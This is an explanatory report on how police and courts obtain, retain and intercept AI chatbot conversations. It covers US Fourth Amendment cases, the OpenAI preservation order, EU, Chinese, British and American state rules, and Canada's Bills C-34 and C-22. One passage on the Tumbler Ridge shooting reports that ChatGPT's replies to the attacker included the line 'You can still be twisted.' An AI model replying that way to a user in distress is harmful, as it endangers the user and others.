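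How easily OpenAI could do this is not public. In a post for Stanford CIS (2025), Pfefferkorn asked how far back the company can search and how much work a search takes. She also asked how it would handle a prompt that matches many users, given its rule that a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts at issue. Read strictly, the rule would bar such searches, but it is a company policy that a judge could override.

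The practice could grow quickly, as it did at Google, where reverse warrants for phone locations came to make up more than a quarter of the American warrants the company received. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one in secret as "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

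Prompts are long enough to be unique more often than search terms are, so a warrant that quotes one exactly may identify one person, as in the Sherlock Holmes case. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court required judges to examine warrants for search histories with "scrupulous exactitude" because searches involve free expression. That reasoning gives users a stronger argument against broad warrants for prompts, because a warrant for everyone who asked about a subject would collect people's private reasoning as well as their interests.

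### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to dialled numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Applied broadly, the doctrine would leave every chat log protected only by statute. The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain at least a week of a phone's location records from a mobile company.

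The Court went further in June 2026, in a case about the May 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police did not know the robber's name, but cameras and witnesses suggested that he had been using a mobile phone. A warrant required Google to supply anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Police then chose a smaller group for closer study, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

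In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data from Google, even though they collected only about two hours of it. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to share his movements with Google by turning on a feature called Location History. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, reasoned that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Justice Gorsuch, the sixth, would have treated the location data as Chatrie's own papers.

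The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether each step had a sufficient basis and described precisely enough what police could take. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled the search unlawful because no judge supervised the steps by which police narrowed the list, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). A different appeals court had already condemned geofence warrants in 2024 as the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. It is therefore unclear whether police can ever get a valid warrant to identify everyone who typed a given prompt.

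*Chatrie* was about location data, but its reasoning supports protection for chats. Kagan compared Location History to a "personal journal", and to emails and documents that users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. Suarez and Mieczkowski think defendants should combine this reasoning with the 2010 *Warshak* ruling, which required a warrant for the content of stored emails. EFF argues that people have the same right to privacy when they ask a chatbot a question as when they write an email.

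The government's best reply is that an email company only carries a letter to somebody else, while a chatbot user wants the company's own machine to process the question. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not truly shared his location because he did not want a third party "to see or use it", and a chatbot user does want the provider to use the prompt. But Google's customers also relied on Google to process their location records, and that did not defeat Chatrie's claim. Chatbot users want an answer, not to have someone read the prompt, so the comparison with email is closer than the government's argument suggests. The case for privacy is weaker if the chatbot passes prompts to outside plug-ins or other companies' agents. The panel that Perkins Coie described warned that a court might then find that too many parties had access.

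Because federal agents already tend to seek warrants, *Chatrie* will matter most when police try to get chats with only a subpoena. It will not matter if the records no longer exist. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and says it can no longer answer warrants for that data. Pfefferkorn suggests that AI companies' lawyers should learn from this, since a provider that cannot search its users' prompts will receive few warrants to do so.

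### Whether police could tap a chatbot live

Everything described so far concerns stored conversations. To read the suspect's questions as they arrive, police would need a wiretap order, and the wiretap statute appears to allow one against a chatbot company. The statute covers electronic communications, which according to Pfefferkorn include traffic between a user and a company's server, and its assistance clause can bind any provider or "other person". A judge could therefore order an AI provider to copy new questions from one account. There appears to be no public example of such an order, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists wiretaps separately in its published table of requests.

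Police seldom have reason to seek a wiretap order. They can wait a week and serve a warrant for the week's saved chats, which is easier than proving that ordinary methods have failed or would be too dangerous. If they served a new warrant every hour, a court might decide that they were evading the wiretap rules. A live tap would be most useful against a service with zero retention, because a user's question is readable on the provider's computers for only a few seconds before it disappears.

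The statute also lets police listen to a communication without an order if one party consents. Courts have often treated a website as a party to its exchanges with visitors. If an AI provider is likewise a party to its users' chats, it could agree to live monitoring without a judge's approval. Providers that insist on warrants have little reason to agree, but users' protection would then depend on company policy.

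A provider might also say that it has no tool for copying one user's chats. The assistance clause requires it to help, but how much engineering a judge can demand is unclear after Facebook secretly defeated the Messenger wiretap in court in 2018. CALEA does not currently require chatbot companies to prepare for wiretaps.

### The order to keep every ChatGPT conversation

In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. It wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, but users were deleting some of them. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations that users expected it to erase.

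On 26 June the trial judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in force. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright. OpenAI said the order did not apply to ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers or to API customers with zero retention. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold some of what it had already preserved.

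Unlike an ordinary preservation order, this one applied to future conversations and to almost every consumer, none of whom was a party to the lawsuit. For four and a half months it worked like a retention mandate, and it covered the content of conversations, which the EU's 2006 directive did not. It gave police no new means of access. But police with a warrant can obtain whatever a provider possesses, so they could have obtained deleted chats that OpenAI kept because of the order.

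The newspaper then sought the conversations themselves. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them, and Stein upheld the order in January. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought they were adequately protected because the sample was a small fraction of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see them. Within three months, Christakis writes, the demand had grown by another 108 million.

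*Colorado Lawyer* argues that the Stored Communications Act probably bars AI providers from giving a user's chats to ordinary litigants under a civil subpoena, because the Act has no exception for private lawsuits. A woman seeking her husband's chats in a divorce would have to demand them from him. The New York Times had an advantage because OpenAI was the defendant in its lawsuit.

### Whether the EU's cross-border evidence rules cover chatbots

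OpenAI serves users in most of Europe through an Irish company. Under the policy it adopted in January 2026, police from another country generally have to send their requests through the Irish authorities, though OpenAI may sometimes answer them directly. Going through the Irish authorities can be slow, and a deleted chat may be gone before the request arrives.

The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, offers a faster route. Since 18 August 2026 a judge in one member state has been able to order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. An order for content normally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and extend this by 30 days. Denmark does not take part, but Ireland, where OpenAI's European company is based, does.

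The regulation probably covers consumer chatbots, because it applies to online services that store or process data for their users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. ChatGPT meets that description fairly well, since it saves conversations and files until the user deletes them, and many people return to old chats. An ordinary chatbot does not fall within the regulation's first category of provider because it is not an electronic communications service under EU law. A provider could also argue that users come for answers and that storage is an extra, like an online accountant's client files, which the regulation's preamble treats as incidental. That argument is much stronger for an API with zero retention.

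Even where the regulation applies, it does not require a provider to keep any data before an order arrives. If a French suspect deleted the question about customs checks in June and OpenAI erased it in July, an order in August would produce the account details but not the question.

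## Logging and reporting duties written for AI systems, 2023 to 2026

A European judge can order a chatbot company to hand over a conversation, but not one that the company has already erased. Some AI safety laws now require companies to keep records of what their systems do, and others require or press companies to report certain users to the authorities. Legislators wrote most of these laws to prevent accidents, child abuse or violence rather than to help police intercept communications, but some of the duties resemble the retention and capability mandates that governments imposed on telephone companies.

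### Six months of logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit, marks exams or helps police and border guards assess individuals. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous, track how it performs after sale and supervise its daily use.

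The Act specifies what the logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems, developers have to work out which events to log to meet the Act's aims.

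Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep any logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. For example, an employer that runs a hiring system on its own servers has to keep the logs. Regulators can obtain logs from the supplier by making a reasoned request, and must treat them as confidential. The Act gives police no general right to see logs, but once a company holds them, investigators can demand them under ordinary criminal procedure.

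These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Like a retention mandate, the six-month rule covers everyone the system deals with, whether or not they are suspects. But a telephone company's retained data show who called whom, while an AI Act log shows how a system behaved when it assessed somebody. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the Act would not require OpenAI to log the drug suspect's question about customs checks. If border guards used a high-risk system to assess the same suspect as a traveller, they would have to keep its logs.

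The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The reports cover harm the system caused, not crimes its users may be planning.

### China's logs, reports and police support

In China, chatbot companies came under a retention mandate without any new law. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires "network operators" to keep network logs for at least six months, a term that covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. The logs must record how the network is running and any security incidents, so the law does not clearly require a company to keep every conversation. Operators must also give the police and state security bodies technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime, and the clause that requires this does not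 mention a court order.

Since January 2023, China has required companies whose AI generates or alters text, images, sound or video to verify users' identities, review what users enter and what the software produces, and keep logs. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a company that finds a user breaking the law with its service must warn the user, limit the service or cut it off. It must also keep the relevant records and report the user to the authorities. Under rules in force since September 2025, a company may supply AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request, but must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

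The 2023 measures prohibit companies from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that could identify a user. This gives users little privacy from the state, because companies can lawfully keep such prompts when another rule requires it.

If a Chinese provider read the drug suspect's question and concluded that the user was smuggling, it would have to keep the record and report it. No American or European law described so far puts that duty on a chatbot company. Chinese providers must also know their users' names, review their prompts and support the police on request, so they have to build much of what a capability mandate would require, even though China's rules don't list technical interception requirements as CALEA does.

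### Child abuse reports from AI companies

US law already required some online providers to report the sexual exploitation of children before today's chatbots existed. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes them to police. The duty applies to the same two classes of provider as the Stored Communications Act, so it is legally uncertain whether it covers every chatbot company. The large AI companies report anyway. The *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* raised the largest services' maximum fine for a first violation of the duty to $850,000.

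OpenAI reports users who upload abuse images and users who ask its models to produce them. It sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Over that period OpenAI also gained many users, added ways to upload images and improved its detection, so the eightyfold rise in reports does not mean that abuse rose as much.

In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million reports linked to AI. Most came from Amazon, which had found known child abuse images in data it had gathered to train models. Amazon could not tell the center where the images had come from, so police could do little with the reports. The statute largely lets providers decide what details to include, so an uninformative report can still comply.

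Congress chose not to require companies to search for abuse material, partly for constitutional reasons. A private company may search its own servers without a warrant, but if the government ordered the search, courts might treat the company as an agent of the state and exclude the evidence. A law requiring AI providers to scan every prompt for signs of violence would face the same objection in American courts. The reporting duty is therefore very different from a retention mandate, since the company keeps only what it has reported, and it is even less like a capability mandate.

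No American federal law requires a company to report a user who seems to be planning a murder. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give police the contents of communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

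In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police because, as OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". That threshold resembles the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

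The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account despite the ban, and that OpenAI discovered it only after the RCMP published her name. Automated detection and human review had both noticed the first account, but the company judged that the information it had was not enough.

OpenAI changed that judgment within weeks. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, wrote that it would now refer the June 2025 account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that reviewers could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. These are company policies, which OpenAI can change again.

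Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. The clinic argued that keeping young people off chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

In September the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The claim is plausible but hard to prove. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there before returning them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have led officers to act on that history, but they already had reasons for concern and might not have done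 anything differently.

Evidence about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT is still emerging. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's replies to the attacker included the line "You can still be twisted." OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

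### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Most of the bill concerns social media, including a minimum age of 16 for accounts, but it also sets separate duties for chatbots. A different bill, C-22, on lawful access, deals with police powers.

C-34 covers AI systems that hold conversations in ordinary language on a public website or app, can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and do not rely entirely on scripted replies. arcanistzed points out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that this wording fits ChatGPT and Claude but may miss a talking toy.

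Section 51 contains the most demanding chatbot duty. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure anyone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. Had the rule been in force in June 2025, and had the attacker's messages met its test, ChatGPT would have had to direct her to such a service, but OpenAI would not have had to call the police.

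Chatbot companies would have to give the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a plan that includes their criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding when to notify police of a risk to someone's life. Because of the words "if any", a company could comply by disclosing that it had no such process. DLA Piper notes that the transparency duty requires companies to publish their policies and statistics, not to report incidents. Publication would still have some effect, because a company would have to defend a weak policy in public.

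The government could add a police-reporting duty later without another vote in Parliament. Section 52 would require companies to take any measures that regulations set out for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and those measures could apparently include notifying the police. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, which reproduces much of the bill's text, criticizes the bill for leaving the question of when to contact police to future regulations. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticizes ministers more broadly for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations.

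The bill's preservation rule applies only to social media. A social media company that blocks content that incites violence, or terrorist or violent extremist content, must keep the content and related data for a year, then destroy whatever it would not normally have kept. The bill sets no such period for a call to violence typed to a chatbot.

Other chatbot duties could encourage companies to keep more chats. Companies must reduce the risk that a chatbot will manipulate a user into an emotional attachment that leads to social withdrawal. As arcanistzed observes, judging that risk may require looking beyond a single conversation. That would be hard for a company that erased each chat immediately.

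Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the most serious offences. But the bill is not yet law. By 5 December 2026 the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to amendments, but the government has a majority and can reject any it dislikes. DLA Piper expects the whole Act to take years to come into force.

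### Britain and the American states

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or operate on a service where users share content with one another. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that other AI-generated images and videos are generally outside the Act. This gap became apparent when Ofcom, the regulator, acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against a tool in X's Grok chatbot that undressed people in photographs.

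The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to close the gap by extending the Online Safety Act, through regulations, to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. They may do this to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI to commit or assist certain serious offences. The second purpose is broad because it concerns what users do with a chatbot as well as what the chatbot produces. Companies that break the Online Safety Act face fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue.

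If ministers extend the Act to chatbots, the parts they apply will determine how closely the extension resembles a surveillance mandate. The duties to assess risks and limit illegal content mostly concern safety. But the Act also contains a duty to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency, and it lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find such content, even in private messages. Applying Ofcom's power to chatbots would come close to a capability mandate, though providers would have to detect material rather than deliver a suspect's conversations to police.

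Ministers have also backed "Jools' Law", which would require platforms to preserve a child's data when the child's death may be linked to online harm, according to Tech Newsday's *The U.K. targets AI chatbots in online safety crackdown* (2026). The rule would work like a preservation order triggered automatically by such a death.

Some US states have acted before Congress. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, the companies must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying users. New York has a similar referral rule, but neither state's law requires companies to call the police.

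A different California law, on the most powerful AI models, does require emergency reports. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. But the law defines these incidents as events such as a stolen model, a loss of control or a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a user's plan to shoot people with an ordinary gun would not qualify.

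| Rule | Data the company must keep | What the company must build | Reports to authorities without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems, at least six months | Automatic logging | Serious incidents |
| Chinese rules | Network logs, at least six months; records of illegal use | Identity checks and content review | Users who break the law |
| American child abuse law | Reported material, one year | Nothing | Apparent offences the company knows about |
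| Canada's C-34, for chatbots | No fixed period for conversations | A way to recognise danger and connect the user to a human | None, unless regulations add them |
| British Online Safety Act, if extended in full | No general log of users | Possibly detection technology | Child sexual abuse content |

Section 51 of C-34 may matter more to police than its place in the table suggests. To comply, a company needs software that examines a live conversation, recognises certain statements and acts at once. Lawful interception instead requires the ability to copy everything from one named account. Both depend on access to readable text as it arrives, so a company that has built the first system would find it harder to argue that the second was impractical.

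### Arguments over a duty to call the police

The best argument for a reporting duty is that a chatbot company may be the only one that knows a user has written about violence, because no other users are there to be alarmed, as they might be by a social media post. In a precedent from outside technology, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A legal duty would also replace the reporting thresholds that companies now choose. OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about whether to report the same account in June 2025 and February 2026, although the law had not changed.

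The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions over months, while a company's reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be joking, writing a novel or using someone else's account. The number of users makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other users would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be planning an attack. Reviewers could dismiss many of the false alarms, but a company facing large fines for missed cases and none for mistaken reports would tend to pass doubtful cases to the police.

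In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* (Epoch Times), Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, predicts that companies will send "false positives" to police even without an explicit duty, giving officers private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's approval to get. C-34 is a weaker example than a true reporting mandate would be, because it penalises companies for failures of safety measures and disclosure, not for deciding against calling the police. But the government accepts that the bill raises privacy questions. Department of Justice Canada's assessment of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

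Neilson also argues that section 51 will force companies to "monitor everything". Section 12 of the bill partly answers this, since it is meant to limit any general duty to search for harmful content. But a service would still have to check what every user writes to interrupt everyone who expresses an intention to kill. Chatbots already process every message, and the large companies already scan for misuse, so the bill would add less monitoring than Neilson implies. The greater risk to privacy comes from storing each flagged conversation for review, which creates a record of people's worst moments that could reach the police. Software that interrupts a chat without keeping a record avoids this risk.

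People may also stop asking for help if they expect a police visit. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people. Most of them threaten nobody else, and sending officers to their homes could do harm. C-34 sensibly sends them to a human crisis worker instead. But it does the same with users who threaten to kill others, and they may not want help.

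A narrow duty could reduce some of these problems. It could cover only serious threats to another person, require a human reviewer to approve each report, protect companies that make reasonable mistakes, and require companies to publish the number of reports they make. Such a duty would probably have made OpenAI consider whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account, but its reviewers already considered that in June 2025. If the law still required an imminent threat, they might have made the same decision not to report it. A looser test would have covered the account, along with many others whose owners never hurt anyone.

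## Canada's lawful access bill and AI services, 2025 to 2026

Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to interrupt dangerous conversations. A separate bill, C-22, could require them to keep metadata and build tools that let police copy a user's chats. The Senate passed C-22 on 3 December 2026 and returned it to the House of Commons with amendments, so it is not yet law. The bill's capability mandate does not mention AI, but its definition of a covered company includes almost any online service.

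### From the failed bills to Bill C-22

Canadian police have wanted a modern capability mandate for more than two decades. The existing mandate is a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice telephony. A Liberal government introduced a wider mandate in 2005, but the bill died within weeks when Parliament was dissolved for an election. Conservative governments introduced bills in 2009 and 2010, but neither passed. In 2012 the public safety minister, Vic Toews, proposed a capability mandate and a power to obtain subscriber details without a warrant. Global News' *Minister says MPs must ‘choose’ victims by fast-tracking lawful access bill* (2026) quotes Toews as saying that people could "either stand with us or with the child pornographers". The remark helped turn the public against the bill, and the government abandoned it the following year.

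In June 2025 the Liberal government put a new version of the lawful access rules into Bill C-2, which was mainly about border security. C-2 would have let police, without a judge's approval, demand basic information about a customer from anyone providing services to the public. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a persistent critic of these bills, thought the rules were on "very shaky constitutional ground". The government moved the border measures to another bill and started again on lawful access.

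The government introduced the resulting bill, C-22, on 12 March 2026. Without a judge's order, police could require answers only from telecommunications companies, and only about whether they serve a particular person or account. Police would need an order to get the customer's details. Diab, in *Ottawa Reboots Its Lawful Access Bill*, also welcomed the extension of the period for challenging such orders from five days to ten.

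C-22 went further than C-2 in one respect by explicitly allowing the government to impose a data retention mandate. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) explains that some of the capabilities in C-2 had "implicitly" required companies to retain data, and that the new wording made this clear. Stating the power in the bill at least allowed Parliament to limit it. The Commons cut the maximum retention period from a year to six months, then passed the bill on 18 June after the government restricted debate.

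### How the capability mandate would work

Part 2 of the bill would create the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act, which would let the government require companies to be ready to comply with warrants and orders. Police would gain no new right to intercept or obtain anything, and would still need a warrant or order under existing law. Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), the text the Commons passed, provides two ways to impose this requirement on companies.

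Cabinet could designate classes of company as "core providers" and set their duties by regulation. The regulations could require them to build and maintain tools for extracting information and giving it to police, to install equipment, and to keep categories of metadata for up to six months. Cabinet would have to be satisfied that each category was essential for effective investigations. The regulations could not require companies to keep the content of communications or a person's web browsing history or social media activities. The schedule meant to list the core providers is empty, so Parliament has voted on the duties without knowing which classes of company will have them.

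The public safety minister could also issue an order to a single company, whether or not it was a core provider. The order could impose any requirement that regulations could impose on core providers, including metadata retention, and could last up to two years. The minister would first have to hear the company's objections and then get approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who reviews certain intelligence decisions. The Commissioner would decide whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable, not whether they were right. This is similar to the British system, but the Canadian government, unlike the British, would not have to contribute to the cost.

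A company could not reveal an order's contents or existence unless the order or the minister allowed it. It could challenge the order in the Federal Court after giving the minister 15 days' notice. The public would learn about orders mainly from an annual report giving their number and the classes of company involved. The minister could redact the report.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $250,000 or, if convicted, a fine of up to $500,000. Those sums are far below C-34's maximum penalties. But each day counts as a separate offence, so a company that disobeyed for a year could in theory owe more than $180 million.

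Two clauses limit what the government can demand. Under one, which closely follows CALEA, a company need not decrypt what a user has encrypted unless the company supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. Under the other, a company need not meet any requirement that would make it introduce a "systemic vulnerability" or prevent it from fixing one. The Commons text defines this as a weakness in protections such as encryption that creates a "credible risk, based on recognized international technical standards" of unauthorised access to secure information. A risk does not count if it affects only people whose data police have authority to obtain.

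The company would have to judge for itself whether a requirement created such a risk. If it refused to comply and a court later disagreed, it could face penalties, though due diligence would be a defence.

### The definition applied to a chatbot company

Suppose the drug suspect lives in Canada and asks a chatbot about customs checks. The bill's definitions of "electronic service" and "electronic service provider" determine whether it covers the company behind the chatbot.

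An electronic service is "a service, or a feature of a service". A chatbot is a service in its own right, while an assistant that a freight company adds to its booking software would be a feature of one.

The service must involve "the creation, recording, storage, processing, transmission, reception, emission or making available of information". Because the list ends with "or", any one of these activities is enough. An ordinary chatbot receives the suspect's question, processes it, creates an answer, transmits the answer and stores both. A provider that promised zero retention would still do all of this except store the question and answer. The information must also be in an "electronic, digital or any other intangible form", and the company must handle it by technological means. Typed text on a server satisfies both conditions.

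Under the bill, an electronic service provider is a person that provides an electronic service "individually or as part of a group". A corporation counts as a person, and the reference to a group makes it harder for a company to avoid the definition by dividing its business among subsidiaries.

The next words, "including for the purpose of enabling communications", matter most for AI, because "including" makes communication one example of what a covered service might do rather than a requirement. A chatbot company therefore could not argue, as it could under EU telecoms law, that nobody is at the other end of the conversation. The bill also has no exemption for information services.

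Finally, the company must provide the service "to persons in Canada" or carry on at least part of its business there. A San Francisco company with Canadian users meets the first condition, and a company that develops a model in Toronto but sells it only abroad meets the second.

A chatbot company therefore meets every part of the Canadian definition, with almost no room for argument. Under the British definition, it is debatable whether such a company provides a telecommunications service. The Canadian definition also covers a company that supplies a model to other firms' apps and never deals with their users, because it processes information for those firms. A website that offers open-weight models for download probably qualifies too, because it makes digital information available, though it would never receive the questions people put to those models on their own computers.

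The same reading covers an online newspaper, a bank and a dentist with a booking page. Most disputes over CALEA were decided by its definition of a covered company, but the Canadian bill's definition would exclude hardly any company in Canada. Companies' protection would depend instead on the limits on what the government could demand and on which companies it chose to target.

An order could make the chatbot company keep the suspect's account details, IP address and times of use for six months, but not the question, because the bill excludes the "substance, meaning or purpose" of what users transmit. The position is less clear if the suspect asks an AI agent to visit websites, because a log of the visits might reveal the suspect's "web browsing history", a term the bill does not define.

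An order could require an AI company to have a tool that copies new questions from one account as they arrive, because the bill's definition of "access" includes interception. As in Australia, the company could argue that the tool would be a systemic vulnerability because an intruder might use it on any account. That argument is harder to make if the company already handles the questions in readable form.

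Some providers run models inside hardware they cannot see into. The decryption clause should protect these providers as long as they do not hold the keys, but it does not specify whether the government could require them to adopt a different design.

Part 1 of the bill, which deals with police access to data, would affect AI providers even if the government never used Part 2 against them. A judge could order anyone who provides services to the public to produce subscriber information if there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and the information would help investigators. This information includes a customer's pseudonyms, email addresses, devices and the services they used, but not their chats. A judge could also authorise police to request the same information from a foreign company, which matters because American companies run the best-known chatbots. Part 1 also confirms that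 police do not need a warrant to receive and act on information that a company lawfully holds and volunteers. This would cover an AI company reporting a user to police, which OpenAI did not do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### What the government told senators

Part 2 of Bill C-22 uses the term "electronic service provider" for almost every online business. When the government introduced the bill, Justice Minister Sean Fraser described electronic service providers more narrowly, as "effectively cell phone companies, internet service providers", Global News reported. His description fits the telecommunications companies that would have to answer police demands under Part 1.

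Public safety minister Gary Anandasangaree was more direct at the Senate committee's first hearing in early November. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that he called the term "deliberately broad". He told senators that the core providers were telecommunications companies, companies licensed by the telecoms regulator, satellite companies and social media companies. In March the government's backgrounder had mentioned only telecommunications companies, satellite providers "and others".

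Senator Hassan Yussuff asked whether the bill covered VPN providers. Anandasangaree said the government had no immediate plan to expand to other platforms but wanted "the ability to do that" as technology developed, and he then brought up AI himself.

Geist reports that officials told the committee the bill could reach AI services and gaming platforms with chat functions, and acknowledged that its language was broader than that of any comparable country they had examined. The bill's wording makes this hard to dispute. Australia's 2018 assistance law comes closest in breadth, but ministers cannot use its notices to impose metadata retention, whereas C-22 would allow a retention order to any provider that meets its definition.

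### The case for the bill and the objections

The government mainly argues that a court order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. According to the backgrounder, companies help only voluntarily outside voice telephony, and some have no secure way to send data to police in a usable form. Investigators have abandoned cases as a result. One MP told the Commons that a provider might be "genuinely unable to comply, not unwilling but unable", according to openparliament.ca. The MP also noted that Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand already had lawful access laws.

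The argument is convincing for a satellite company that has never built a wiretapping system, but much weaker for chatbot providers, which store most conversations and already hand them over. The backgrounder gives no count of the stalled investigations, and CIPPIC, the public-interest law clinic, lists an "absence of justification" among its objections to Part 2. The comparison with allies is also selective. Britain and Australia allow longer retention than C-22 would, which supports the government's case, but the United States exempts online services from its capability mandate and has no general retention mandate for them.

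Police groups asked senators to pass the bill without further changes. *No Compromise* (Geist, 2026) reported that they opposed a rule that duties must be "necessary and proportionate" and a shorter retention period. Apple, Google, the VPN company Windscribe, the Canadian Bar Association and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce raised concerns on the last day of testimony. Signal told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

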